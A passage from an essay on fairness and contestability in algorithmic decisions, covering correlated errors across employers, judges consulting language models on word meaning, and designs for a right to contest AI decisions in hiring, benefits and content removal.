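This reconciles the two ideals only when someone knows which facts matter. In borderline cases, the decisive fact is often one that the rule's drafters never considered, and the decision-maker may learn of it only by hearing from the person affected. But hearings unfairly favor people who speak well. Written procedures put poor writers at a disadvantage, and the Court in *Goldberg* worried that many welfare recipients could not write effectively. Letting people choose whether to respond orally or in writing would reduce both problems.

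Creel and Hellman argue that the harm of arbitrary algorithms comes from their scale. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces denies other applicants one job. If every employer buys software with the same quirk, those applicants can't get work anywhere. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about 2 in every 1,000 qualified applicants (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). If they use the same system, all five reject 300 in every 1,000, even though the average error rate is the same.

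Buying from different companies may not be enough, because systems trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Creel and Hellman therefore propose keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one model misjudges would then have a chance elsewhere. This would reduce repeat consistency, since the same application could succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

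Defenders of a uniform system can argue, as defenders of sentencing guidelines do, that its owner can correct a mistake for everybody at once. That helps only if somebody looks for the mistake and the owner has a reason to fix it. Choosing a model at random makes more sense for hiring than for benefits. A job applicant can try another employer, but Ruth has only one benefits agency, and a random choice would make her income depend on luck. An independent reviewer who does not rely on the same model would help her more.

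### Who makes the contestable choice

Whether someone who sells at cost carries on a business depends partly on the rule's purpose. Pruss and Allen argue that judges cannot leave such choices to a model, because someone has to decide which context counts. They cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of "sex" in a 1964 law disagreed about whether the law protects gay and transgender employees. The justices could not have determined whether attitudes in 1964 were relevant by measuring how people use the word.

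Pruss and Allen concede that verdicts might become more consistent if every judge used the same model with the same prompt. But the people who wrote the prompt, selected the training data and designed the model would then be making the subjective choices, and a litigant would find those choices harder to see. A judge could remove personal bias just as thoroughly by tossing a coin, but either way would fail in the duty to decide. They would let a judge consult a model about what "vehicle" usually means, as one flawed piece of evidence, but never ask it whether a parent with a stroller broke the park's rule.

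One objection is that judges hide their choices too, as the sympathy effect in the war crimes experiment suggests, and a recorded prompt may be easier to examine than a judge's motives. But examining the prompt only reveals the choice, and someone still has to defend it. A stronger objection is that no official can personally consider every post on a large network. People could instead be held responsible for the policy and for contested cases. The network's managers would decide publicly whether selling at cost counts as business, and a named reviewer would answer for applying that decision to Ruth.

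She would also need a way to make them answer. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process, and see merit in extending it to private companies. They distinguish designs in two ways. Lawmakers can fix the details of the process in advance or merely declare that people may contest, and they can provide only a process or also specify the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) gives notice requirements and deadlines as examples of details that lawmakers might fix. Applied to Ruth, the four combinations might look like this:

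| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | She has 30 days to object, and a person must answer within 14 | The same deadlines, and she wins if she shows that she made no profit |
| Details left open | She may contest the decision | She may contest it, and wins if the decision was unreasonable |

A right to contest with no set procedure adapts easily to new systems, but it lets the network design the process for challenging its own decisions. Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce across millions of decisions, but a company can meet every deadline and still reject every objection. Stated grounds make it harder to reject everything. A profit test would give Ruth and Tom the same answer, but it would also produce some bad results, such as protecting a large seller that loses money.

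For the removed post, fixed deadlines and an answer from a human would probably be enough. The payment decision also requires stated grounds and a rule about what happens to the payments between the decision and the review, because a right to an answer within 14 days helps Ruth much less if her payments stop on the first day.
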